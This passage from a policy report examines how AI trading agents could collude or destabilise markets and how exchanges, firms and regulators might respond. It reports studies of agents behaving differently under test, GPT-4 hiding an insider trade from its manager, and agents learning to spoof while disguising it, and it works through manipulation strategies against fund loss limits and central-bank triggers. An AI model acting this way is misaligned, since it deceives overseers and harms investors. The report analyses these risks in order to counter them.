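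Delaying every message equally would not help, because all five firms' messages would arrive a millisecond later and the odds would stay the same. An equal delay protects only orders whose price the exchange itself updates, and only if the exchange's own information is not delayed.

A delay that applies to incoming orders but not to market makers' cancellations has a drawback for investors. Someone who sees 100 shares offered at $10.01 and sends an order may find that the offer was withdrawn during the millisecond delay. A market maker can also display more shares than it wants to sell, because it will usually have time to withdraw them.

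Nasdaq's compulsory wait for patient investors, described earlier, is a related measure, and the repeated changes to its length show how hard it is to choose one. Aquilina and colleagues list speed-bump proposals by five other exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange, between 2015 and 2019. Regulators had to rule on some of these proposals but had not broadly agreed on which measures, if any, were appropriate.

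### Minimum price steps

Exchanges also set the smallest permitted difference between two prices, known as the tick size. If the tick size is one cent, a market maker willing to sell at $10.005 has to offer at $10.01. A large tick size therefore prevents agents from undercutting each other by small amounts, and can affect whether they compete at all.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022) models this with learning market makers that repeatedly choose how far above an asset's value to set their selling price. The lower offer usually sells first, but network delays sometimes let the higher one sell first. In one version, two agents each choose a markup of 1 or 2, and an agent that undercuts the other makes the sale 88% of the time.

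If both agents choose a markup of 2, each makes half the sales and earns 1 on average. An agent that cut its markup to 1 would make more sales but earn only 0.88, so neither has a reason to cut. If both choose 1, each earns 0.5, and an agent that raised its markup to 2 would earn only 0.24, so this outcome is stable too. With most of the algorithms in the study, the agents ended up at one of these two outcomes depending on where they started, and about three-quarters of possible starting points led to the lower markup.

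A smaller step removes the expensive outcome. With a step of 0.5, an agent whose rival charges 2 can charge 1.5, which sells 73% of the time and earns about 1.10, so undercutting now pays. The formula in the paper gives these stable markups for the same market:

| Price step | Lowest stable markup | Highest stable markup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

In this way, an exchange could cap what agents gain by holding back without having to prove that they are colluding. However, the agents take longer to settle when the step is small. More seriously, the cap did not hold for ordinary Q-learners, which often settled above the highest stable markup, with one agent earning less than the other and never correcting its mistake.

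Human traders have used coarse prices in a similar way. Cartea and colleagues cite a 1994 finding that market makers, who could quote in eighths of a dollar, avoided the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Many people saw this as tacit collusion, and it helped bring about the American switch to decimal prices.

Real exchanges have changed their price steps often enough to show some of the effects. In 2009, newer European exchanges cut their steps for shares that also traded in Oslo and elsewhere. *Tick Size Wars* reports that they immediately took business from the established exchanges. Trading costs fell and volume rose, with the largest improvements in shares whose spread had been stuck at the old minimum. *Not Too Big, Not Too Small?* (Wu, Foley and Svec, 2024) compared assets on a cryptocurrency exchange whose steps went up with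 assets whose steps went down, and likewise found the largest changes where the step had been keeping the spread wide.

But the price step can be too small. If it is a tiny fraction of a cent, an agent can jump ahead of everyone waiting at a price by improving it by almost nothing. Few traders will post a large offer if an agent can undercut it so easily. Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec (2022), in *When Bigger is Better*, found that such small steps encourage this undercutting and harm the market.

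### Auction rules and collusion

The format of an auction can also affect whether learning agents compete. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning agents bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to both, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Bids were in steps of 0.05, and competition should have pushed them to 0.95. The agents ended up bidding competitively when the winner paid the loser's bid (a second-price auction), but the average bid settled at 0.24 when the winner paid its own bid (a first-price auction).

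The difference comes mainly from what the winner learns. Suppose both agents bid 0.20, and then one tries 0.60 and wins. In a second-price auction it pays the other agent's bid of 0.20, so it has no reason to lower its own bid. In a first-price auction it pays 0.60 and gradually learns that 0.25 would also have won, so the two agents' bids keep returning to low levels.

Banchio and Skrzypacz raised bids to competitive levels by telling both agents, after each first-price auction, the lowest bid that would have won. The agents used this to update their estimates for every possible bid. If the rival now bids 0.40, an agent can see at once that 0.30 would have earned nothing. Without that information, the agent keeps its old high estimate for 0.30, and both agents return to lower bids. Google began giving advertisers the same information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions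 to the first-price format.

These were advertising-style auctions for one item, and a share market is more complicated. A batch auction resembles the second-price format in that a buyer that bids high usually pays less than its bid. But the result depends heavily on the bidding software, so choosing a format for shares on this evidence would be rash.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023, revised March 2026) varied the auction format, the number of bidders and the bidding software together. The format made almost no difference to the seller's revenue when the bidders were Q-learning agents that valued the item equally, which conflicts with the large gap that Banchio and Skrzypacz found. Second-price auctions raised more with another kind of learning agent, which also uses information about each auction, while first-price auctions raised more with software that spreads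 a fixed budget over many auctions, as large advertising platforms use.

Low bids from budget-limited software can look just like collusion in the data, so a regulator could easily choose a remedy that makes things worse. Adding bidders was a more reliable remedy in Rawat's simulations. It raised revenue with every type of software, and for the learning agents it mattered more than any other factor.

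Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied how an online marketplace should be designed when its sellers set prices by algorithm. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as evidence that platform rules, like auction formats, change whether algorithms collude.

### "The Market Is the Reward"

Chen and colleagues take the idea of redesign furthest in a paper published in November 2026. They want researchers, who usually keep the market fixed and try to improve the trader, to design the market as well, with AI performing or adjusting some of its functions. The market's rules determine which actions earn a learning agent its reward, so whoever writes the rules also helps train the agents.

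One proposal divides a market into four functions: posting offers, producing information, deciding how contracts pay out, and matching orders. A designer would choose the rules for all four together to maximise a stated goal, such as accurate prices, without leaving any person worse off than a reference level. Formally, the designer chooses rules θ to maximise J(θ, π*(θ)), where π*(θ) is how people and agents behave once they have adapted to the rules. Their adaptation makes the choice difficult, because a rule that works well with today's agents may work badly after they adapt.

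The team tested the idea in a simulated prediction market with up to 60 contracts, each of which paid out if a particular dataset was released within 12 days. Ten people traded through strong agents and ten through weak ones. Ten slow traders acted for themselves and traded in only 30% of the steps. The market scored higher when its prices predicted outcomes well, and lost half a point for every contract that paid out wrongly. When each function pursued its own goal, the average score was 2.62. Designing the functions together raised the average by 79%, to 4.69, on the same budget and produced a higher score in 37 of 40 simulated worlds.

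The gain came mainly from the trading rule. Slow traders lost 3.4 on average under continuous trading, where agents always acted before them, but gained 9.2 under batch auctions. The rule made no difference in a market with only agents. The researchers had written down their predictions beforehand and reported that an important one failed. They had expected joint design to help more as evidence became more useful for settling contracts, but part of that gain shrank instead.

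Two Claude models then read news about the contracts and estimated the probabilities in six of the worlds. Batch auctions again raised the score in all six, but they no longer protected the slow traders, who did slightly worse than before. The models' estimates were more moderate than the simple agents', so under continuous trading the models had not moved prices as far ahead of the slow traders.

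How much a stronger agent gained depended on how the market paid for information. When the market paid only for new evidence, people represented by the stronger model, Sonnet, earned 12.5 more per episode than those represented by Haiku. The difference fell to 2.9, less than the margin of error, when the market paid for every report, including repeats. But in the main simulation, paying for every report also nearly tripled the number of contracts that paid out wrongly. A rule that improves the market's information may therefore widen the gap between strong and weak agents, and a designer would have to decide whether better information or a smaller gap matters more.

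The experiment with Claude left out the most important part of the argument because the models had no chance to learn what each market rewarded. They gave their estimates once, and the researchers reused those estimates under every set of rules. The results show that rules can change who gains from given beliefs, but they provide little evidence about how language-model agents would behave after months of trading under new rules.

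Chen and colleagues accept that fixed rules are easier to understand and audit, and that fixed rules should be used wherever the benefit of learned rules disappears under proper safeguards. They also warn against giving one operator too many functions. If the same company trades in a market and decides which contracts pay out, it can profit by deciding wrongly.

### Slower hedges and rival exchanges

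Waiting for an auction makes hedging harder. A market maker that sells an index fund often wants to buy the shares in it immediately, in case their price rises. With an auction every tenth of a second, it has to wait and cannot be sure what it will pay. The price of a share with daily volatility of 2% typically moves about 0.4 basis points in that time. This is close to the 0.5 basis points that Aquilina and colleagues attribute to races, but the two aren't equivalent, because a random move is as likely to help the market maker as to hurt it, while a sniper always costs it money. The risk grows when markets are volatile, or when related assets trade in auctions that end at different times.

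The theory behind batch auctions also applies best to public news. If some investors have private information, market makers in an auction may be able to charge more than their costs even under perfect competition. Letting traders make their orders depend on the imbalance between buying and selling would solve this in theory, but it would also make the auction more complicated.

A bigger practical problem is that traders can go elsewhere. When Aquilina and colleagues wrote, US shares traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. If only one exchange introduced auctions, its customers would have to wait while its rivals traded continuously. The exchange might also lose income. Modern exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees, according to a16z crypto, an arm of a venture capital firm, in its summary of a talk by Budish. Ending the speed race would make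 data and speed less valuable.

Traders do sometimes choose auctions. Chen and colleagues report that on Euronext Amsterdam, the closing auction has drawn business away from the continuous order book. In 2020 the order book handled 65% of trading in large companies, leaving out firms that trade for themselves, but by 2025 it handled less than 45%. The European price-step cuts also show that a new rule can attract customers. But exchanges will compete by offering whatever brings in orders, which may not make the whole market work better. A regulator that wanted batch auctions everywhere would probably have to require them.

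### Agents adapt to new rules

Agents will still look for profit under the new rules. *What Makes HFTs Tick?* reports that after one market reduced its price step, fast traders began taking many more of the standing offers, often at the expense of slower traders. Smaller steps let prices change more often, and the fastest traders could react first to each change. A measure that helps investors by narrowing spreads can therefore also give snipers more opportunities.

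Batch auctions could have a similar side effect. With one every tenth of a second, a US trading day of six and a half hours would contain 234,000 auctions. The agents in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment learned to keep their bids low over a million auctions, which would take just over four trading days. If six firms dominated these auctions as they dominated the London races, the same few agents would meet repeatedly, and low bids are easiest to sustain under those conditions. The single price might discourage this, but that needs testing with the agents firms actually use.

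Redesign also does little about agents that all want the same trade. In the earlier example of 20 agents selling at once, an auction would stop them from racing one another and give buyers a fraction of a second to respond, but there would still be 60,000 too many shares for sale. Aldridge notes that a well-designed market can produce efficient prices even when traders are naive, assuming their mistakes are independent. Agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake, and an auction would then combine their orders into one wrong price.

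## The case for building limits into trading agents

A limit on order size or a new auction format restricts what a trading agent can do, but it doesn't change the agent's goal. An agent that learns from profit will keep looking for profitable behaviour that the rules still allow. Some people therefore want to build limits into the agent's goals and training. They also argue that outside controls act too late, because a regulator investigates after the damage and a trading halt starts only once prices have moved a long way.

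The fullest version of this argument comes from the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall, a former trader. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he used a thought experiment about two agents to ask what might happen if neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies by themselves. Hall said he did not see such risks in the market at the time.

### Val, which trades on value

The first agent, Val, estimates what an asset is worth, buys when the price is lower and sells when it is higher. Its firm trains it on past prices and economic data, then adjusts it by having people choose between pairs of actions. Val gets new information into prices quickly, so markets become more accurate at first. It also outperforms human traders, and investors move their money to it. Hall had seen this happen in very fast trading. Early in his career he raced other people to trade on US employment figures,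 but he thinks no sensible person would now expect to win that race.

When most of the money follows similar strategies, the profit on each trade shrinks, so a fund has to borrow more to earn the same return. If a trade earns 1%, a fund that invests ten times its own capital makes 10% before borrowing costs. If competition cuts the profit to 0.25%, the fund has to invest 40 times its capital to make the same 10%, and a price move of 2.5% against it wipes out that capital. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia. The Federal Reserve coordinated its rescue.

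Neural networks can also be confidently wrong. In a 2014 experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network identified it as a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could likewise switch an agent from buying to heavy selling. Its managers would struggle to tell whether the agent had made a mistake or found something important in the data.

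Hall accepts that a market full of such agents could be as varied as one full of people, and that new models may add variety at first. But his stated intuition is that firms will eventually settle on the best design, because nobody will pay for a worse one.

### Flo, which trades on other traders

Hall's second agent, Flo, predicts what other traders are about to do. It will sell an asset that is already cheap if it predicts more selling. Some fast algorithms already make simple predictions of this kind by sending small orders and watching the response. Hall worries that an agent like Flo will learn that sudden price moves are profitable, and then learn to make them bigger.

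A trading agent that would push prices down for profit could be hard to spot. In a small example, a fund must sell all its shares if the price falls to $98, and an agent called Flo can make $8,000 by trading around that forced sale. Pushing the price down costs Flo $5,000 for each dollar. When the price is $100, reaching $98 would cost $10,000, so Flo does nothing. When bad news takes the price to $98.50, reaching $98 costs only $2,500, so Flo pushes the price down. Its goal and training haven't changed, but after looking harmless for months, it has made a fall worse on the day the market was weakest.

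Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, 2026). Economists use that phrase for the problem of delegating decisions to someone whose interests differ from your own. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026).

### The rule book as a constitution

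Human traders can also profit from instability, and the law on market abuse is supposed to stop them. Hall therefore suggests training agents on the regulator's rule book. He takes the method from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which in 2022 trained a language model on a written list of principles it called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers.

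Applied to trading, the method might have an agent that needs to buy 1,000 shares draft a plan to display a large offer to sell, wait for others to lower their prices, buy from them and cancel the offer. The agent would then check the plan against a rule banning orders that give a misleading impression of supply, and replace it with an ordinary bid. After training on many such corrections, it should stop producing the first kind of plan.

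Rule-book training suits language models, which can read rules. A Q-learning agent has only a table of numbers, so its developer would have to turn every rule into a forbidden action or a deduction from the reward. Hall does not expect one solution to fit every firm. He is also unsure that regulators need to require rule-book training, because they already hold trading managers responsible for what their algorithms do. His view on this is close to that of people who would rely on firms and existing rules.

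An agent can also do harm without breaking any rules. If it correctly expects a wave of selling and sells first, it may mislead nobody, but it still makes the fall worse. Teaching it the law on manipulation would not prevent this.

### Tests and loss limits

Hall wants firms to test agents before release in simulated markets with many other agents, to learn how an agent reacts and whether its training has given it a hidden tendency to amplify shocks. Checking that the firm would survive a crash is not enough. The results also depend on the test conditions. In the example above, a test would reveal the problem with Flo at any starting price between $98 and $99.60, but not at $100.

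Replaying the crash of 1998 would show only how the agent handles those conditions, and nobody can test every possible condition. Hall therefore also recommends adversarial tests, which search for the inputs that cause the worst behaviour. A tester might take an hour of prices, change different prices by a cent, one at a time, and see how the agent's orders change. The tester keeps the change with the largest effect and repeats the process until the agent does something dangerous or time runs out.

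An agent can pass a long series of tests and still have rare failures. If it breaks no rules in 1,000 random test scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an agent making 10,000 similar decisions a day could break the rules about 30 times daily.

For this reason Hall also wants strict loss limits, constant monitoring and a kill switch. But he points out that similar loss limits at many firms can set off a wave of selling. Loss limits can also be exploited, as Flo does with the fund's $98 limit in the example.

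A more cautious option is to use neural networks only to find trading signals and let a simpler, more predictable program act on them. Hall understood that firms were already doing this in 2024. In his view, a manager who chooses the more complex system is responsible for any harm the simpler one would have avoided.

### Breeden on public goals

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, discussed the subject at a European Central Bank conference in June 2026. In *Agents of change* (2026), she said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned that agents might respond similarly in a crisis, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones or from public policy.

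In her speech, Breeden raised the possibility of going beyond rule-book training by including public-policy goals in an agent's objective, to discourage lawful but harmful trades as well. She presented this as a question for research. The Bank is studying it in simulated markets, partly through a joint experiment called Project Logos, along with possible market-wide halts and kill switches.

She also said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human to check everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". For example, if an agent sends ten orders a second and a person needs five seconds to check each one, the firm needs 50 people to watch that one agent, and every order arrives at least five seconds late.

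Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, took the speech as a sign of regulation to come. Breeden was more careful, saying that better governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed". Still, this is quite different from what Hall had told MPs the previous October.

Many financial firms already restrict their agents in some way. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main figures from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the respondents, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services in general, so the figures for trading alone may be quite different. A restriction on an agent's actions is also much easier to write than a public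 goal.

### A penalty for disruption

Breeden gave no formula for a public-interest objective. The simplest would subtract a penalty from the agent's profit:

reward = profit − w × disruption,

where w is a weight that sets how much profit the agent should give up to avoid one unit of disruption. With w at zero, the agent pursues only profit. With a very high w, it stops trading.

The two-trader market from the start of this report shows what happens when a firm adopts such an objective. Each agent knows that the asset is worth 12 more than its price, and each unit bought raises the price by 1. Let disruption be the amount by which an agent's own order moves the price, and set w to 3. The first agent now maximises

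x(12 − x − y) − 3x,

and its best order falls from (12 − y)/2 to (9 − y)/2. If its rival still cares only about profit, the orders settle at 2 and 5.

| Who has the penalty | First agent's order and profit | Second agent's order and profit | Total price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 units, earns 16 | 4 units, earns 16 | 8 |
| First agent only | 2 units, earns 10 | 5 units, earns 25 | 7 |
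| Both | 3 units, earns 18 | 3 units, earns 18 | 6 |

The firm that adopts the penalty alone loses more than a third of its profit. Its rival buys more and earns 25, and the total price movement barely falls. Investors would soon move their money to the rival, for the same reason they moved it to Val. A careful firm might accept this for a while, but the penalty is unlikely to spread voluntarily.

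If both firms adopt the penalty, each earns 18, which is more than either earned without it. But if only one firm then drops it, that firm's profit rises from 18 to 25. An authority would therefore have to require every firm to build the penalty into its agent, and check that they do.

In the last row, the orders of 3 units and profits of 18 match what the two agents would get by colluding. A weight of 3 also maximizes the firms' combined profit in this market, so firms asked to agree on a common weight would have a commercial reason to pick it. Although the penalty is meant to protect the public, it would then make the market less competitive. Sellers would get a lower price, and the final price would be less accurate, at 6 below the asset's worth instead of 4.

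### Measuring disruption

The penalty went wrong because it treated every price movement as harmful, including movement towards the asset's true value. A better measure would count only the part of a movement that later reverses, since a lasting change probably reflects real information. However, the agent would learn the size of its penalty only after the reversal, and a long fall caused by forced selling might count as harmless because it had not reversed yet.

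Any measure also gives the agent something to work around. Hall notes that an agent pursues whatever its developer puts into the reward, even if that was only a rough stand-in for the real aim. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it to control behaviour.

An agent penalized for moving a price by more than 0.1% in an hour can avoid the penalty by splitting its order. Suppose it wants to buy 4% of a day's trading volume in a share with daily volatility of 2%. The square-root formula given earlier, with its constant Y at 0.5, gives a price move of 0.5 × 2% × √0.04, or 0.2%. If the agent buys 1% of the day's volume in the first hour and 3% in the second, each stage moves the price by about 0.1%, so it avoids the penalty but causes the same total movement. Splitting the order does have some benefit, because it gives other traders more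 time to respond. The agent could also trade a related asset that the penalty doesn't cover, which would move the disruption elsewhere.

A measure limited to the agent's own trades would miss much of what Flo does. In the price-impact simulations described earlier, hiding an agent's orders from the other traders cut the price movement by about nine-tenths. An agent that starts a chain reaction with a small sale could therefore cause a large fall and pay for only a small part of it. But charging it for everyone's reactions would be unfair, because an ordinary investor who happened to sell first would pay for the whole crash.

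Even a perfect measure of each agent's own effect would not capture their combined effect. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee warned in its November 2026 assessment that automated decisions could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each system followed its intended objectives. Likewise, in the earlier example of 20 agents selling 5,000 shares each, any one sale would cause little disruption by itself, so each agent's penalty would be small.

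### Disclosing objectives, tests and limits

Supervisors could check for shared weaknesses if firms had to disclose each agent's objective, test results and limits. They might find, for instance, that 15 firms had loss limits at nearly the same price, or that none had tested its agent in a market where lenders withdrew. Disclosure would also help enforce a common penalty, because a firm that quietly dropped the penalty would be breaking a specific duty.

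Under MiFID II, EU regulators can already require a firm to describe its algorithmic strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and its testing. A new duty would add the agent's training objective and make disclosure routine.

Disclosing objectives confidentially to a supervisor is safer than publishing them. If rivals knew that a fund had to sell at $98, they could take advantage of the fund without an agent as skilled as Flo. Publishing objectives could also help firms coordinate, since each could confirm that the others were holding back.

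Firms do not fully know the objectives of some agents. Hall points out that training on human choices produces a reward function that nobody has written down. A firm can disclose how it trained such an agent and what happened in tests, but it has no formula for the objective to hand over. Simplified explanations of a network's behaviour help only a little, because one explanation may fit several networks that behave differently in unusual conditions.

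### Limits that wear off

Further training can erase a limit that an agent learned earlier. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so adjusting them to fit new data may overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rules about crises are especially at risk because an agent may go two years without a crash, and every update in that time fits it to calm markets. A Q-learning table is safer in this respect because trading in calm conditions does not change the entries for a crash.

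Hall proposes that managers keep reinforcing the rules and that firms keep testing. Firms could, for example, include simulated crashes in every round of training. Freezing the agent before release would also prevent forgetting, but with the drawback described earlier.

Interacting with other agents can also weaken a limit. An agent that has learned to hold back in a falling market will lose money whenever its rivals sell first. If it keeps learning from profit alone, it will learn to sell first too. Hall also warns of opponent shaping, in which one agent influences what another learns. Testing before release cannot rule out either problem, because the agent changes afterwards.

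### Agents that behave differently under test

Hall wants tests to show whether an agent values following the rules or has merely learned not to get caught. Suppose a forbidden trade earns $10,000 and carries a fine of $100,000. An agent that expects to be caught 5% of the time faces an average fine of $5,000, so the trade is profitable on average. In a test where the firm sees everything, the same trade loses $90,000, so the agent avoids it and passes the test without having learned to follow the rule in the market.

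An agent can behave differently in a simulator and a real market only if it can tell them apart, and the simulator may make that easy. For example, the price-impact simulations lacked the partial price reversal that follows a large order in real markets, and an agent could learn to recognise a simulator from that alone.

In her speech, Breeden cited evidence that some models already behave differently in tests than in real use. now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that she also compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and act differently when watched, and said that a human must answer for the model. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added in November that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

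In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a company that needed better results. The model received an inside tip about a merger and traded on it, although it had information that management disapproved of insider trading. It then consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers built the scenario to make the forbidden trade attractive, so the result is weak evidence of how often current agents would do this. But it shows that an agent can break a rule it has been given when it is under pressure, which rule-book training has to prevent.

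### Duties to clients

A penalty for disrupting the market can also make an agent act against its client's interests. For example, a pension fund asks its broker to sell 100,000 shares at $50 during a sharp fall, and the broker's agent has such a penalty. The agent is slow to sell, and the price drops another 3% before it starts. The fund receives about $150,000 less than it would have from an immediate sale at $50, while other investors benefit from the calmer market.

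In normal conditions the two aims are mostly compatible, because selling slowly also reduces the price impact that the client bears. They conflict in a crash, when the penalty matters most. MiFID II requires firms to take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result for their clients, so a broker that slowed its selling to protect the market might breach that duty. Clients could agree to the penalty in advance, but a client that refused could sell before those that accepted. A firm trading with its own money has no such conflict, so a regulator could start with those firms. For brokers and fund managers, the regulator would first have to decide how much a client can lose for the sake of market stability.

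## The case for giving supervisors their own AI systems

A private agent with built-in limits still works for its owner. Another option is to let private agents pursue profit and give a public authority its own agent to pursue stability. Supporters argue that people cannot keep markets stable unaided, because a crisis among fast agents could be over before officials agreed on what was happening.

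*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, by the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2025), gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts with the choice a bank faces when bad news arrives: stay (keep its assets or buy more) or run (sell assets and withdraw its lending). Running from a false alarm wastes money. In a real crisis, the first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt, so each bank has to guess what the others will do. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion, according to lecture slides by Danielsson (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*.

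AI agents face the same choice, to stay or run, but make it faster. They absorb the shock almost at once if they all stay, but if they all run, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make markets calmer on most days but crashes worse, which could mislead supervisors whose risk indicators show only the calm.

They also argue that a private agent will consider how officials are likely to respond. It has less reason to run if it expects the central bank to lend within minutes, but it may run today if it expects officials to hold a meeting tomorrow. A slow authority could therefore make a crisis more likely before it makes any decision.

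Ordinary supervision is slow because it relies on PDF reports, periodic inspections and conversations. Meanwhile, a firm can use AI to search for gaps in the rules. It might find, for example, a derivative that works like a loan but counts for less under borrowing limits. Competition pushes firms to adopt such tools, but supervisors face no equivalent pressure.

All of this is theory, and it assumes that banks will let AI control their cash. Danielsson's slides describe bank treasury departments, which manage that cash, as already among the largest users of AI in banking. But few financial firms so far let AI act alone.

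### Engines, links and automatic support

Danielsson and Uthemann want each authority to have its own AI engine, run by the staff responsible for financial stability and not by the IT department. Authorities often cannot legally share confidential data, but with federated learning, each would train a copy of the model on its own data and share only the resulting weights, which would be combined into a common model. In a 2025 paper for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, they write that there is practically no way to recover the data from the weights. That is probably too confident, because researchers have extracted training data from other neural networks.

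The second proposal is a direct link between the supervisor's system and each firm's, which would allow tests that no bank could run by itself. The supervisor could ask 20 banks' agents what they would do if government bonds fell by 2%. Suppose each would sell $1 billion of bonds, but buyers would take only $8 billion of the $20 billion total. If the supervisor then asks about a 5% fall and each agent would sell another $1 billion, it has found a point at which selling leads to more selling. It could then test whether an offer of central bank loans changes the answers.

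But the answers would not bind anyone. A bank has a reason to make its agent appear stable, and the agent may behave differently when tested. A supervisor could compare the answers with what the agents later did, but that comparison would come too late in a crisis.

The third proposal is support that starts without a human decision. In the simple form, the central bank lends once a market indicator passes a preset level. Borrowers must pledge assets worth more than the loan. With a 10% discount, known as a haircut, a bank that pledges $100 million of bonds can borrow $90 million, so the central bank is still covered if the bonds lose 8% of their value. Danielsson and Uthemann add that large non-banks might also need access.

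In the more ambitious form, the authority's AI would watch for growing weaknesses, use the links to simulate possible interventions, and carry out the best one, with or without a person supervising. Danielsson and Uthemann think authorities will probably need both forms. But the simple form needs no AI, since officials can write the rule years ahead and an ordinary program can apply it. Their argument about speed supports automatic lending more strongly than it supports an AI that chooses the intervention.

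### "The Agentic Regulator"

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a wider system of oversight with four layers:

- A module beside each AI model watches its inputs and outputs and can restrict or isolate it within milliseconds.
- The firm's own system combines reports from all these modules with information such as position limits, and can stop models across the firm.
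- Agents run by the regulator collect anonymised data from many firms, look for patterns that no single firm could see, and pass on compulsory new limits.
- Independent auditors run their own checks.

The paper's case study is spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders the trader intends to cancel. Suppose agents at three firms each place a fake offer to sell 3,000 shares. Each firm sees one unremarkable order, while the regulator's agent sees 9,000 shares offered and withdrawn together.

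Kurshan and colleagues described this system but did not build or simulate it. Its components come from earlier simulations. In one, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as market making. When the researchers trained it against a second network that tried to detect spoofing, it eventually had to become an honest market maker to avoid detection. In other simulations, a reinforcement-learning trader rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing by itself. Training it with feedback from a spoofing detector made the behaviour much rarer.

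Those results suggest that the first layer could work, at least against spoofing that the detector has learned to recognise, but they do not test the regulator's layer. According to the paper's abstract, the case study shows the layers isolating harmful behaviour in real time. In the case study itself, however, the regulator's agent only logs the pattern and asks people to investigate. Only the firms' controls act within milliseconds, so this design still relies heavily on firms to restrain their own agents.

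### What central banks have built

The systems that authorities use are much more modest. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023, last revised June 2024) described them, on anecdotal evidence, as mostly routine forecasting, basic text analysis and low-level data processing. Authorities generally rely on the same few models that firms use. Danielsson's August 2026 slides name one exception, the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model.

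The Bank of England has done some of the groundwork for the proposed links. In 2024 it ran a simulated crisis in which participants could change their strategies as conditions developed, and Danielsson and Uthemann suggest building on this with AI. According to now Finance, its partners in the research on herding include Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Breeden (2026) said in her June speech that AI should transform how central banks manage such risks, and that they need to think as hard about this as about firms' use of AI.

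In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025), of the BIS and the Bank of Canada, tested OpenAI's o3, a language model, in the related job of managing a bank's cash during the day. In one scenario the bank had $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and it might soon have to make an urgent $10 payment. The model delayed both small payments to keep the full $10. It made sensible choices in the simple scenarios without special training, but its answers varied slightly more as the researchers added conditions.

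This agent worked for a bank, and its caution shows how private and public goals can conflict. The banks waiting for those $1 payments may need the money to make payments of their own. If their agents are equally cautious, payments stop, even though each agent has protected its own bank. Aldasoro and Desai note that such delays can end in gridlock, but they tested one agent at a time and left interactions between agents for later research.

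None of these projects puts a public AI system in charge of an intervention. Nasdaq's learning system for order delays comes closer, but it belongs to an exchange and adjusts the delays by fractions of a millisecond.

### Trading against the supervisor

Private agents will also try to predict a public agent that intervenes. Suppose a bond trades at $96, and a fund gives it a 60% chance of recovering to $100 and a 40% chance of crashing to $80. Keeping the bond is worth 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $80 = $92 on average, so the fund sells now at $96. Other funds do the same calculation, and their selling helps cause the crash.

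Now an authority announces that whenever the price falls to $95, its agent will buy enough bonds to raise it by $3. The fund's worst case improves from $80 to $98, and keeping the bond is worth $99.20, so the fund keeps it. If every fund does so, the price may never reach $95 and the authority may never have to buy. Danielsson and Uthemann have this effect in mind when they argue that credible automatic support can change private agents' behaviour before a crisis starts.

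But an agent like Hall's Flo can use the same announcement. If pushing the price down costs it $5,000 per dollar, as before, it can spend $5,000 to move the price from $96 to $95, buy 4,000 bonds, and sell them for $3 more each once the authority has bought. It makes $12,000 on the bonds, or $7,000 after the cost of moving the price, at the public's expense. This is profitable whenever the price starts less than $2.40 above the trigger.

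The authority could keep the $95 trigger secret. If Flo knows only that the trigger is equally likely to be $95, $94, $93 or $92, it has to push the price down by $2.50 on average to find it. That costs $12,500 for a gain of $12,000, an average loss of $500. But the first intervention reveals the trigger, and after that Flo can make $7,000 each time the price is a dollar above it. If the trigger never changes, Flo therefore has good reason to accept the initial loss.

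A random rule avoids this by drawing a new trigger from the same four prices every day. Flo then can't infer today's trigger from yesterday's intervention, and each attempt to push the price down from $96 loses money on average. The fund is still reassured, because its average price in a crash is $96.50.

Officials could also decide each case themselves. In this example, the fund estimates a 50% chance that they would act in time in a real crisis, and Flo estimates a 25% chance that they would be fooled by a fall it had engineered.

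| Rule | Fund's average value from keeping the bond | Fund's choice at $96 | Flo's average gain from pushing the price down |
|---|---|---|---|
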